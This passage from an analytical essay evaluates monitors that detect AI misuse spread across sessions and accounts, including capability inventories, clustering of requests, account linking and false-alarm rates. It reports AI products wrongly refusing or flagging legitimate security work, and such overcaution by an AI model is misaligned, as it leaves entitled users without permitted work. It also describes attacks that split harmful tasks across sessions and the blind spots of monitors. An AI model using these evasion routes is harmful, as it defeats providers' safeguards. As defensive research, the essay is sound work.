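Both of those monitors could also read the user's messages, whereas Magnet reads only the model's side of the conversation, which may be a mistake. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some harmful outputs look harmless without the prompt that produced them, so Anthropic's newer safeguards evaluate the prompt and output together. In the paper's tests, people trying to defeat the safeguards found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt after this change.

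Reading only outputs should help when an agent refuses, because a refusal adds nothing to the count. Other monitors handle refusals badly. Pramod and colleagues tested conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. With most models, even the monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these conversations.

### How the inventory works

For each attack of concern, experts write down the capabilities it requires. After session *j*, a language model reads the assistant's outputs and produces a binary vector *v*ⱼ with one position for each capability on the list. A position holds 1 if the session demonstrated that capability and 0 if it did not. The user's inventory is the bitwise OR of all these vectors:

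*V* = *v*₁ ∨ *v*₂ ∨ … ∨ *v*ₙ.

This means that a position in *V* is 1 if it was 1 in any session. If *R* is the set of capabilities that one attack category requires, Magnet flags the user when

(number of capabilities in *R* that *V* contains) / (number of capabilities in *R*) ≥ *θ*,

where *θ* is a fraction that the operator chooses.

Suppose a category requires five capabilities, A to E, and *θ* is 60%, so that three of them trigger a flag:

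| Session | A | B | C | D | E | Inventory afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (1 of 5) |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A (1 of 5) |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A, D (2 of 5) |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A, B, D (3 of 5), flag |

Session 2 was unrelated work and session 3 produced A again, so neither changed anything. An analyst who receives the flag can see which three components the user has.

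Unlike the two selective memories in the previous section, Magnet would permanently record the salesperson's Monday search for contracts, if an expert had put it on the list. It also needs little compute and storage, since the language model reads each session once and a list of 200 capabilities takes up only 25 bytes per user. But an analyst can't use those 25 bytes to check whether the model marked the right capabilities. That requires keeping the conversations, or at least the relevant parts.

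The main weakness of an expert list is that it covers only attacks somebody has already thought of. Isak and Dressman compare such a list to signature-based detection, in which security software searches for known threats, and leave discovering new attack patterns to future work.

### Do separate sessions help an attacker?

Before testing detectors, Isak and Dressman measured how much an attacker gains by splitting up a task. They built a simple agent with five tools and gave it two harmful goals, one involving online fraud and the other a crude weapon. They ran each goal 20 times in each of three ways on each of nine models, for 1,080 runs in total. Another language model scored the results against a checklist, and a run counted as a success if it met at least half of the items.

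The average success rate was 18.7% when the whole task was in one prompt, 26% when the parts arrived one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part went to a fresh session. Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures in separate sessions, which suggests the models were less likely to recognize the harm.

With 360 runs per method, the standard formula gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 15–23%, 21–31% and 32–42% for the three rates. The first two overlap slightly, although Isak and Dressman say that none of them do. The increase from one conversation to separate sessions, which is the one that matters for goal tracking, is clearer.

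The averages hide large differences between models. Splitting the task did not meaningfully help against Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol supplied almost nothing useful for either goal, whichever method was used. Some models are therefore vulnerable to tasks split across separate sessions, but two goals are too few to tell how common this is.

### How well Magnet detects the attacks

The detection test used 336 scenarios. The innocent ones mixed real ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection, with failed attack attempts. All three detectors used the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the same list of capabilities.

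The first method judged each session separately. The second kept only the 20 messages in the history most similar to descriptions of the listed capabilities, and judged those together. It was a smaller adaptation of the bounded memory from Azarafrooz. The third method was Magnet.

Isak and Dressman compare the detectors by F1. Here it is the harmonic mean of recall *R* and true precision *P*, not the substitute used in CSTM-Bench:

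F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96.2% | 44.6% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 94.5% | 72.0% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | about 95.5% | 75.0% | 84.0% |

(The figure for Magnet's precision follows from its recall and F1.)

Nearly all of the improvement came from looking across sessions. Using a compressed history instead of separate sessions raised F1 by 20.8 points, and using Magnet instead of the compressed history raised it by another 2.2. The published rates are consistent with 168 attacks and 168 innocent cases, which would mean the compressed history caught 121 attacks and Magnet caught 126.

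A difference of five attacks is weak evidence that Magnet is the better detector. In the best case for Magnet, it caught every attack that the compressed history did, plus five more. Even then, two equally good detectors would produce a result this one-sided, in either direction, about 6% of the time by chance. The scoring may also have favored Magnet, because an attack counted as successful if it produced enough items on a checklist, and Magnet uses a similar rule to raise a flag.

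Two further tests do little to distinguish the detectors. In one, Isak and Dressman mixed more and more innocent sessions into the attacks. They had argued that this would weaken a compressed history, but it had little effect on any detector.

In the other, they repeated the messages from one attack session up to 25 times. Recall for the compressed history fell from 59% to 43% at the highest level of repetition, while Magnet's stayed between 62% and 73%. At 15 copies, however, the compressed history had higher recall, at 71% compared with Magnet's 62%. A bitwise OR can't lose a capability once it is in the inventory, so the changes in Magnet's recall probably came from the language model that reads the sessions. That model may have missed things in longer text or given different answers on different runs.

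The tests have other limits, most of which Isak and Dressman acknowledge. They covered only two kinds of harm and assumed that each attacker used a single user ID and that the agents had no persistent memory. Counting half the checklist as success was a convention, and another cutoff would have changed the numbers. Isak and Dressman also do not report what fraction of a category Magnet required before it raised a flag, although false alarms depend heavily on that choice.

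### Innocent users with long histories

None of these tests followed an innocent user as their history grew. Isak and Dressman added innocent sessions to attacks, which tests only whether ordinary work can hide an attack. Ordinary work could also come to look like an attack, because Magnet's inventory never shrinks. It keeps every component that an innocent person happens to obtain and every box that the language model ticks by mistake.

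A simple calculation shows how serious this might be. Suppose again that a category has five capabilities and that three trigger a flag. Suppose also that each capability turns up by chance in 1% of an innocent user's sessions, independently of the others. These numbers are an illustration, not a measurement of Magnet. After *n* sessions, the probability that the user has any given capability is

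*q* = 1 − 0.99ⁿ,

and the binomial formula gives the probability of having at least three of the five:

P(flag) = 10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

After 20 sessions, *q* is about 0.182, and the three terms are 0.0404, 0.0045 and 0.0002, for a total of about 4.5%. After 200 sessions, *q* is about 0.866 and the total is 98%. The table also shows what happens if the operator requires four or five capabilities:

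| Sessions | Innocent users flagged at 3 of 5 | At 4 of 5 | At 5 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 50 | 31% | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 74% | 40% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 86% | 49% |

A developer who starts ten agent sessions a day would reach 200 in a month of working days.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that each capability appears in 1% of sessions. If the rate were only 0.1%, the chance of a flag would take about 200 sessions to reach 4.5%. For many people and many kinds of harm, the true rate is probably lower still. But the rate varies widely among innocent users. Isak and Dressman give code that sends email as an example of a capability, and honest web developers often need it. Someone whose job produced each of the five capabilities in 10% of sessions would have a 98.5% chance of a flag after 20 sessions.

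Assuming independence is also unrealistic, since people who need one component of a project often need the others. This correlation would make false alarms rarer among people in unrelated jobs and more common among those whose work resembles the attack. But a provider would watch for more than one kind of attack, and with ten such kinds that had no capabilities in common, 37% of innocent users in the original example would trigger at least one flag within 20 sessions.

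WildChat conversations are a weak test of this problem because few of their users are likely to need the same components as an attacker. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, built a harder test. They took 91 programming tasks that models refuse to do, split them into 365 components, and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same components. They then tested several detectors, including one that was told exactly which component each request would provide and added everyone's requests to a single shared record. In the main test, this detector had to refuse about 22% of the innocent requests to stop every attack.

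That percentage doesn't carry over to Magnet, which keeps a separate inventory for each user and so doesn't mix up strangers' requests. Another of the group's results is more relevant. Five of eight scoring methods distinguished requests for the listed pieces from unrelated traffic very well, with an AUC between 0.97 and 0.99. But once the researchers removed a giveaway phrase from the test data, none of the eight did much better than chance at telling an attacker from an innocent user who wanted the same piece. A better language model would help Magnet recognize capabilities, but recognizing them was already easier than telling these users apart. Sun and colleagues recommend that every test of such a defense include innocent users who ask for the same capabilities as attackers.

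### Time windows, higher thresholds and a separate intent signal

One possible fix is to let old entries expire. Splunk's widely used system for analyzing security logs includes a rule with a similar time limit. The rule, which is off by default, groups the findings about a person or machine if they involve enough different attack tactics within seven days.

In the example above, a window of 20 sessions would keep the share of innocent users over the threshold at 4.5% at any given moment. But 200 sessions contain ten non-overlapping windows, and the chance that an innocent user is flagged in at least one of them is 37%, which is much lower than 98% but still far too high. A window also discards the evidence that a long record is supposed to preserve. If someone gathers the components over three months, a seven-day window may never contain more than one of them.

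Raising the threshold helps for short histories, as the table shows, but not enough for long ones. Even if the operator waits until a user has all five capabilities, about half of innocent users will trigger a flag within 200 sessions. A real attacker flagged at that threshold would also already have everything they needed.

It would make more sense to treat some capabilities as stronger evidence than others. Splunk's *risk incident rule ideas* suggests requiring particular combinations of alerts and giving more weight to higher-risk events, especially over periods as long as 30 or 90 days. Suppose capability E appears in only 0.01% of innocent sessions, and Magnet flags only users who have it. Then Magnet could flag at most 2% of innocent users after 200 sessions, however many of the other four capabilities they had. But this works only if the attack has a rare component, and some attacks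 consist entirely of ordinary ones.

Isak and Dressman would probably reply that Magnet should work alongside labels for untrusted content and the separate intent signal they recommend. Intelligence agencies have traditionally taken a similar approach, judging a threat by both intention and capability, according to *Intelligence Agencies' Threat Assessment on Terrorism-Based Threats*.

Suppose a monitor flags only users who trigger both Magnet and an intent detector, and that the intent detector wrongly flags 1% of innocent users. If its errors are independent of Magnet's, the share of innocent users flagged after 20 sessions falls from 4.5% with Magnet alone to 0.045% with both. After 200 sessions, it falls from 98% to 0.98%, which is barely below the 1% that the intent detector would flag alone. For users with long histories, Magnet would therefore contribute almost nothing, and the decision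 would depend almost entirely on the signal that Isak and Dressman consider easiest to disguise.

An intent signal could still use evidence that Magnet ignores, such as refused requests, which add nothing to a user's inventory. The Iranian malware developer described earlier, for example, made openly malicious requests that Claude refused.

### Whether an inventory tracks a goal

A Magnet flag means only that the user has much of what is required for a goal that an expert wrote down beforehand. Magnet doesn't measure goal continuity, because *V* doesn't record purpose, order or date. The inventory would be the same whether the user had obtained A, B and D for one project or for three unrelated jobs in different years.

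The detection test reflected this by counting a failed attack attempt as innocent, even though the person in that scenario had a harmful goal throughout. A detector that correctly recognized the goal would have lost points for a false alarm.

This may be acceptable for some harms. If a complete set of components has practically no honest use, a provider can justify withholding the last one without knowing the user's intent. The same evidence is a much weaker basis for accusing someone of misuse, since the honest sales manager would have the same inventory as the salesperson.

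An inventory would come closer to tracking a goal if it counted only components that were connected to each other. Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues (2018), in *HOLMES*, did this for intrusions into computer networks. Their system divides an attack into seven stages and gives each stage a severity score, *S*ᵢ, and a weight, *w*ᵢ. It raises an alarm when the product of the weighted scores reaches a threshold *τ*:

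*S*₁^*w*₁ × *S*₂^*w*₂ × … × *S*₇^*w*₇ ≥ *τ*.

A stage that has not occurred gets a score of 1, so it leaves the product unchanged. Unlike Magnet, HOLMES generally counts a later stage only if information has flowed to it from an earlier one, for example when a program that arrived in the first stage later reads a confidential file. HOLMES therefore needs no time window and can connect steps that are far apart. On recorded data with nine attacks, the highest score for innocent activity was 338 and the lowest for an attack was 608.

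A similar rule for AI agents might require that something produced in one session reappear in another, as when the salesperson's Friday letter goes to the customers in Wednesday's spreadsheet. In some of the attacks Isak and Dressman staged, a session also received material from an earlier one. This rule would remove many of the coincidences in the calculation above, since components from unrelated jobs would no longer be counted together. But Magnet would have to read what users put into a session as well as what comes out, and it would miss components that someone combined outside the service.

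Even connected steps can be innocent. When Milajerdi and colleagues ran HOLMES live for two weeks, it raised some false alarms about system administrators who had logged in from untrusted addresses. HOLMES added up everything each administrator did afterwards, and some of the totals passed the threshold. Each administrator's actions were connected because they were all part of the job.

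## Linking related activity across many accounts

HOLMES could connect an intruder's steps because it recorded how information moved through one network. An AI provider has no such record linking accounts, and Magnet would have produced 29 separate inventories for the fake-news operator in Bangladesh, one for each Claude account. To find people like this, a provider has to compare accounts. The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built in 2026 does this by grouping requests by topic, regardless of who sent them.

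### How the monitor works

The monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. An ordinary stateless monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model turns the same text into an embedding, so that the system can compare its meaning with that of other requests.
3. The system compares this embedding with the center of each existing cluster (a group of similar requests) and puts the request in the nearest one.
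4. Each cluster keeps its suspicious requests, and the system adds up the highest scores.
5. If the total is high enough, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to allow the new one.

The routing rule in step 3 is short. Let *e* be the embedding of the new request, *c*ⱼ the center of cluster *j*, and *M* the number of clusters. The nearest cluster is

*j*\* = arg max ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩, for *j* from 1 to *M*,

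where ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩ multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The more alike the texts are, the higher this value tends to be. If it reaches a threshold *τ*, the request joins cluster *j*\* and the cluster's center shifts slightly toward it. Otherwise, the request becomes the first member of a new cluster.

For example, a hospital's network administrator asks an agent which servers still run an outdated program. Suppose *τ* is 0.6, and the request scores 0.74 against a cluster about checking software versions and 0.41 against one about repairing databases. The request joins the first cluster, along with requests from strangers at other organizations.

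The obvious alternative is to regroup all past conversations whenever a request arrives. With *N* conversations and embeddings of length *d*, that takes on the order of *dN*² operations. For 27,500 conversations, roughly the size of the larger test, it means comparing about 380 million pairs. If those conversations formed 500 clusters, the routing rule would need only 500 comparisons. The cost of a request is then

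*T* = *O*(1) + *O*(*dM* + *M* log *M*) + *qC*,

where the first term is the ordinary monitor, the second is comparing and sorting the clusters, and *C* is the cost of the model that reads across accounts. Since *q* is 1 when the system calls that model and 0 otherwise, most requests never incur the largest cost.

In step 4, several weakly suspicious requests can together trigger a review. Suppose the system requires at least three requests that score 0.4 or more, with a combined score of at least 1.5. Three accounts whose requests score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would trigger a review together, but not individually. A thousand requests scoring 0.1 would not trigger one, because only the highest scores count. These thresholds are invented; Brown and colleagues tuned theirs on separate data. A single request can also go straight to review if its score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal.

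The reviewing model receives a summary of the cluster and excerpts from the conversations, each with a score and a session number. It is instructed to decide first whether the evidence comes from one session or several, and to give much more weight to a pattern that several sessions share. This weighting is sensible if the sessions belong to one attacker. But an honest developer who opens ten sessions on the same project also produces evidence in several sessions, and so do ten strangers with the same job.

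### Tests on simulated traffic

Brown and colleagues staged 50 hacking campaigns, each spread over several conversations, and hid them among records of agents doing ordinary programming and web tasks. They repeated the test five times with different innocent conversations. The ordinary monitor and the stateful one both used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from April 2025, so the comparison isolates the effect of the shared memory.

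| Innocent conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Innocent conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The most impressive result is in the last two rows, where the ordinary monitor had to refuse more than twice as many innocent conversations to catch 85% of campaigns. The advantage is more modest at equal false-positive rates, since 11 percentage points is only about five campaigns out of 50. The ordinary monitor also did surprisingly well against campaigns designed to look harmless one conversation at a time. It had several chances to catch each campaign, and a single refusal counted as a catch.

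The stateful monitor did worse when there was more innocent traffic. With ten innocent conversations per attack conversation, it reached 87.2% recall while refusing at most 3.09% of the innocent ones, but with a hundred it had to refuse 4.30% to reach 85.0%. Chance probably explains part of the decline. If a review requires five requests above a certain score, and 1% of innocent requests exceed that score by accident, a cluster of 100 innocent requests would qualify for review about 0.3% of the time and a cluster of 1,000 about 97% of the time. The operator can raise the threshold, but then a real campaign has to produce more evidence before anyone looks at it. A large provider would have far more than a hundred innocent conversations for each harmful one.

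The innocent traffic was also easy to tell apart from the attacks, because it came mostly from ordinary software work. The test policy prohibited practice hacking exercises, and few of the innocent users would have been doing anything similar. On a real service, many customers test computer security for a living, and their requests would fall into the same clusters as an attacker's. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in the reviewing model's instructions that the policy can block legitimate defensive work.

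Stateful monitoring also detected attacks sooner. With a hundred innocent conversations per attack conversation, time to detection fell by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Some of this gain comes from missing fewer campaigns, because a missed campaign is counted as if detection had taken its full length. Brown and colleagues say that the flags came before the most harmful stages of an attack, but 25 harmful steps is still a lot to let through.

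Ordinary users would hardly notice the monitor, because for about 99% of requests the delay was close to that of the stateless monitor alone. The remaining requests had to wait for the reviewing model, which would mainly affect people whose work looks suspicious.

### Repeated attempts leave traces

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user IDs. Unlike a real attacker, they could see the monitor's scores and cluster assignments.

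Brown and colleagues found that an earlier version of their method could split a single campaign between neighboring clusters, which delayed the review. The final version therefore considers a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one. Ambiguous requests also stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused many false alarms, so the researchers removed duplicates and showed the reviewing model only the most suspicious examples.

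The monitor was built for tasks divided among accounts, but in the exercise it unexpectedly also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, because people who failed once tried again with a variation, often under a new user ID. The more related activity there was in other sessions, the more often the monitor flagged a harmful request. The flagging rate also rose as the earlier part of the same conversation grew from under 2,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 8,000, but then it leveled off.

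This is some of the best evidence that a record spanning many sessions contains information that a single long session lacks, but it probably overstates the effect. The testers attacked the same few dozen practice targets for two months, and each had a strong reason to keep adjusting whatever had almost worked. An attacker who succeeds on the first attempt leaves no series of failures to find. The monitor may also have recognized only persistence in trying to get past a safeguard, which is useful evidence of bad intent but weak evidence of the person's eventual goal.

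### Suspicion by similarity

A monitor like this assesses a group of similar requests rather than one person's history, and the group may include unconnected people. The hospital administrator could ask about outdated software on Monday and get an answer, then ask the same question on Friday and be refused only because several strangers had since asked suspicious questions about similar software. By contrast, Facade, Google's insider threat detector, treats behavior as less suspicious when colleagues behave similarly.

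The reviewing model can also detect a campaign correctly without knowing which accounts belong to it. Suppose a cluster contains suspicious requests from 40 accounts, and one attacker controls four of them. The model could be right that someone is running a campaign, but the other 36 accounts would be innocent. Brown and colleagues' system refuses individual requests rather than banning the whole cluster, which limits the harm to innocent users. A provider that used the same clusters to close accounts would need much better evidence about each account.

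Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, describe the same danger and try to avoid it. Their monitor receives only the text of requests, with all users' requests mixed together, and embeds them with two models. They trained one model to place the parts of a harmful task close together even when their subjects differ. They left the other unchanged to measure ordinary similarity, and used it as a check against treating innocent people with related interests as coordinated attackers. In their tests, TwinGate recognized more than 76% of harmful aims with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

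Bowen Sun, the first author, also led the later study that tested detectors on innocent requests for the same pieces of code that an attacker would need. Sun, Zhao and colleagues allowed each detector to refuse at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated requests. Within these limits, TwinGate stopped none of the attacks. At settings that met only the 1% limit, it refused 43% to 63% of unrelated requests. An adaptation of Brown and colleagues' monitor also stopped no attacks within the limits, but this did not directly test the original monitor.

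The choice of innocent requests probably explains much of the difference between TwinGate's two results. In the first test, these requests came from general collections of instructions. Few innocent users would have wanted the same things as an attacker, so recognizing a dangerous subject was often enough to tell them apart. In the second test, the innocent users and the attacker wanted the same code. More generally, Sun and colleagues show that when a provider cannot link identities, monitoring requests alone cannot both give robust protection and rarely block innocent people.

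### What can link accounts

The missing information has to come from outside the requests. If four of the 40 accounts in the example had paid with the same card, an investigator would have good reason to examine those four together and much less reason to suspect the other 36.

Anthropic has used such links on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, which an honest developer could easily produce. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which is harmless by itself but suggests distillation when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times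 from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The repetition revealed the activity, but Anthropic used other evidence to identify who was behind it. It compared network addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic was accusing its own competitors and does not say how many accounts it linked by mistake, so the case shows that thousands of accounts can be linked, but not how accurately.

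The case also shows how innocent people's requests can end up in a network of accounts. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Even a correct link between two such accounts would not prove that the same person wrote the requests.

**Payment.** A shared card is fairly strong evidence that accounts have the same owner, but a parent may pay for several children and a company for hundreds of employees. Card matching also doesn't work for free accounts, like those of the Iranian malware developer. A provider could require a card from everyone, but this would exclude people who don't have one and would usually give the provider a legal name to attach to conversations that are now close to anonymous.

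**Network.** Every website a user visits automatically receives their IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet, but many users often share one address. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that internet providers short of addresses put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one, usually without the customers' knowledge. In data from their employer, Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, the typical shared address had about the same proportion of automated traffic as other addresses (4.8% compared with 4.7%), yet websites limited traffic from shared addresses three times as often.

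This burden falls mostly on people in Africa and parts of Asia, where address sharing is most common. An AI provider that linked accounts by address would repeat the mistake and combine the histories of strangers. It could avoid much of the harm by first identifying shared addresses and giving them little weight. Giotsas and Fayed built a classifier that distinguishes, with 98% accuracy, between addresses that internet providers share among customers, addresses of privacy services and addresses used by a single customer.

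A website can also recognize a device by combining details such as its screen size, installed fonts, time zone and the way it draws graphics. Georgetown Law's *Digital Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that a project by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that 83.6% of browsers had a unique combination. Companies already sell this technique for detecting fraud. It can link accounts that share neither a card nor an address, even if the user clears their cookies.

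The same property makes fingerprinting intrusive. People can't see it happening or delete the result, and it can connect things they deliberately kept apart, such as a work account and a private conversation about their health. The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO (2024), says fingerprinting is "not a fair means of tracking users online". The ICO was objecting to its use in advertising. Preventing crime is a better reason to use it, but users have no more control over it. Fingerprinting is also less useful for agents than for chat, because many agents send their requests from a rented server with no browser or screen to examine.

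An official identity document is the strongest link between accounts. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that the company may ask for a government ID, and possibly a selfie, before it allows access to certain models or features, and that each person can verify only one account or organization. This limit helps investigators link accounts afterward and also makes a second verified account hard to get. People who fail the check keep the access they already had, so a provider can require verification for its most dangerous capabilities without requiring it for everyday use.

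Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for a few uses. A contractor, Persona, holds the ID and face images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is and to meet its safety and legal obligations. It does not say whether these purposes include searching for a banned person's other accounts, which a monitor that works across accounts would need to do.

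Collecting ID documents creates its own risks. A stolen ID image is a more lasting problem than a stolen password, because people can't simply change their face or date of birth. *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in 2025 hackers breached a contractor for the chat platform Discord and obtained the government IDs of more than 70,000 users. The verification company Persona was not that contractor, but in February 2026 researchers found nearly 2,500 of its files on the open internet. The files showed that Persona's software could compare faces with watchlists and search for negative news coverage. Persona's chief executive replied that the files were public interface code and that customers choose which checks to use.

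Many people also can't pass such a check. About 800 million people, or one in ten, have no official ID, according to World Bank figures presented at the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. OpenAI accepts IDs only from a list of supported countries, and its staff can't override a failed result. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries and lets people ask for help after a failure, but it refuses digital IDs and temporary paper ones.

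A credential that proves someone has only one account without revealing who they are could reduce the loss of privacy. Sun and colleagues list such credentials among possible remedies, along with payment, reputation and limits on how fast an account can make requests. Someone would still have to check each person before issuing the credential, so people without documents would gain little. Even a perfect check at sign-up verifies only the person who opened the account. The thieves who hijacked Claude users' login sessions in August 2026 would have had their victims' verified status, and a monitor that linked accounts by identity would have attributed the thieves' requests to the victims.

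## False alarms, legitimate security work and the response to a flag

A provider that has correctly linked several accounts still has to decide whether their owner is doing anything wrong. The share of its flags that are correct depends on both how rare misuse is and how good the monitor is. Many honest customers do work that looks like an attack, so the provider needs a way to check a flag before taking drastic action.

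### Why most flags are wrong when misuse is rare

Suppose a monitor has a recall of *r* and a false-positive rate of *f*, and a share *b* of all accounts belong to attackers. The attackers it catches make up *rb* of all accounts, and the innocent people it flags make up *f*(1 − *b*). Precision is the first group's share of the two together:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

This is a form of Bayes' theorem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that watches a computer network for intruders. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each affects ten records, 20 records in a million are evidence of an attack. A detector that recognizes all 20, and raises a false alarm on only 1 innocent record in 100,000, has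 a precision of

0.00002 / (0.00002 + 0.00001) ≈ 67%.

Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 lowers precision to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's performance, and expected security staff to start ignoring an alarm that was usually wrong.

AI accounts present the same problem. In one of Brown and colleagues' tests, the monitor that groups similar requests from different accounts had a recall of 65.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.47%. Suppose a provider with a million accounts, 100 of them belonging to attackers, got the same rates:

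- attackers caught: 100 × 0.658 ≈ 66
- innocent accounts flagged: 999,900 × 0.0147 ≈ 14,700
- precision: 66 / (66 + 14,700) ≈ 0.4%

At ten minutes per flag, human review would take almost 2,500 hours, more than one full-time employee can work in a year. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 15,000 for half of the flags to be correct at the same recall.

This calculation assumes that each account has one conversation. With 20 conversations each, and independent errors, about 26% of innocent people would trigger at least one flag. Long agent sessions also raise the chance of a false flag. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests a detector that reads a model's internal activity, using innocent sessions of up to 1.02 million tokens. If a monitor checked a session of that length every 10,000 tokens, and each check had an independent 1 in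 1,000 chance of error, the session would have about a 10% chance of being flagged.

The formula also shows why a precision figure from a balanced test means little on its own. In terms of odds, it becomes

odds after a flag = odds before × (*r* / *f*).

A precision of 95% on a test set that is half attacks means that *r* / *f* is 19. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, the odds before a flag are 1 to 999, and the odds after it are 19 to 999. Precision is then about 2%. The table applies the same conversion to Brown and colleagues' monitor and to Magnet, which counts the capabilities a user has obtained and had a precision of about 95.5% in Isak and Dressman's balanced test:

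| Monitor | Half of cases are misuse | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 95.5% | 18% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Brown and colleagues' monitor | 98% | 31% | 4.3% | 0.4% |

The two rows don't show which monitor is better, because the two tests used different innocent traffic. A single monitor's false-positive rate can also vary. Pramod and colleagues found that it can rise well above the intended limit in conversations where the agent refused a harmful step.

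### Review in stages

A provider can treat a flag as a reason to look again. These numbers would be a decisive objection to monitoring if it instead punished everyone its monitor flagged. A monitor that uses little compute can screen all traffic, a more capable model can review whatever the first one flags, and a person can read the cases that remain. Attackers make up a larger share of the cases at each stage, so the same error rate produces fewer false alarms for each attacker caught.

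Suppose a second review of the accounts flagged in the example above correctly keeps the flag on 80% of the attackers and wrongly keeps it on 1% of the innocent people.

| Stage | Attackers remaining | Innocent accounts remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After the monitor | 66 | 14,700 | 0.4% |
| After the second review | 53 | 147 | 26% |

A person could spend an hour on each of the remaining 200 cases and finish in five weeks. But each stage misses some real attackers. The monitor alone catches 66 of the 100, and only 53 reach the human reviewer.

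The improvement requires the second review's 1% false-positive rate to hold for the innocent people the monitor flagged, not just for innocent people in general. The rate will be much higher if whatever confused the monitor also confuses the second reviewer. Suppose 1,000 of the 14,700 innocent accounts belong to professional security testers, and the second review wrongly keeps the flag on 60% of them but only 1% of the others. Then 737 innocent accounts remain flagged, and precision is about 7% instead of 26%.

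Errors probably repeat most often when both stages read the same transcript. Brown and colleagues' monitor already has two stages, a score that takes little compute and a review that takes more, and the 1.47% remained after both. A third model that read the same excerpts might well agree with the second, and so might a person who began with the model's explanation of why the user looked suspicious. A further stage helps most when it adds a fact the earlier ones lacked, such as whether a website's owner had agreed to the test.

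### People whose work looks like an attack

Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. Vulnerability researchers look for flaws in software so its makers can fix them. Both may spend weeks on one target, keep notes on their progress and return to whatever almost worked, as the hackers Anthropic caught did.

Tracking goals more accurately would not solve this problem. Suppose the million accounts include 100 attackers and 2,000 security testers. A monitor that perfectly identifies everyone who persistently tries to break into computer systems would flag all 2,100, but its precision as a detector of misuse would be under 5%, because only the 100 attackers are misusing the agent.

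Other occupations have the same difficulty, and they differ in how easily people can show that their work is legitimate:

| Person | Persistent aim that a monitor might see | Evidence from outside the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tester | Getting into one organization's systems | A contract with the owner that lists the systems |
| Vulnerability researcher | Finding usable flaws in a product | The maker's rules for outside researchers, or flaws the person reported earlier |
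| Biologist | Learning how a dangerous microbe spreads | An employer, a laboratory and an approved project |
| Fraud investigator | Working out how a scam operates | An employer and a case file |
| Novelist | Planning a believable crime | Often nothing until the book comes out |

A long record can still help distinguish a legitimate tester from an attacker. A tester normally stays within an agreed list of systems and writes a report for the client, while an attacker may sort stolen data by value. A monitor that measures only how long someone has pursued a goal will miss these differences in behavior, and an attacker can imitate some of what a tester does.

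Security workers have reported many wrongful blocks. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in April that Claude Code had suddenly started refusing vulnerability analysis and exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw), which had worked days earlier. One researcher tried to resume several sessions and got the same error every time. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a customer paying £90 a month complained of regular flags while checking their own code for weaknesses. They had become worried that asking ChatGPT any security question could lose them their account. These complaints don't measure how common such mistakes are, but they show that a flag can discourage legitimate defensive work even without a ban.

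### Verified access for security work

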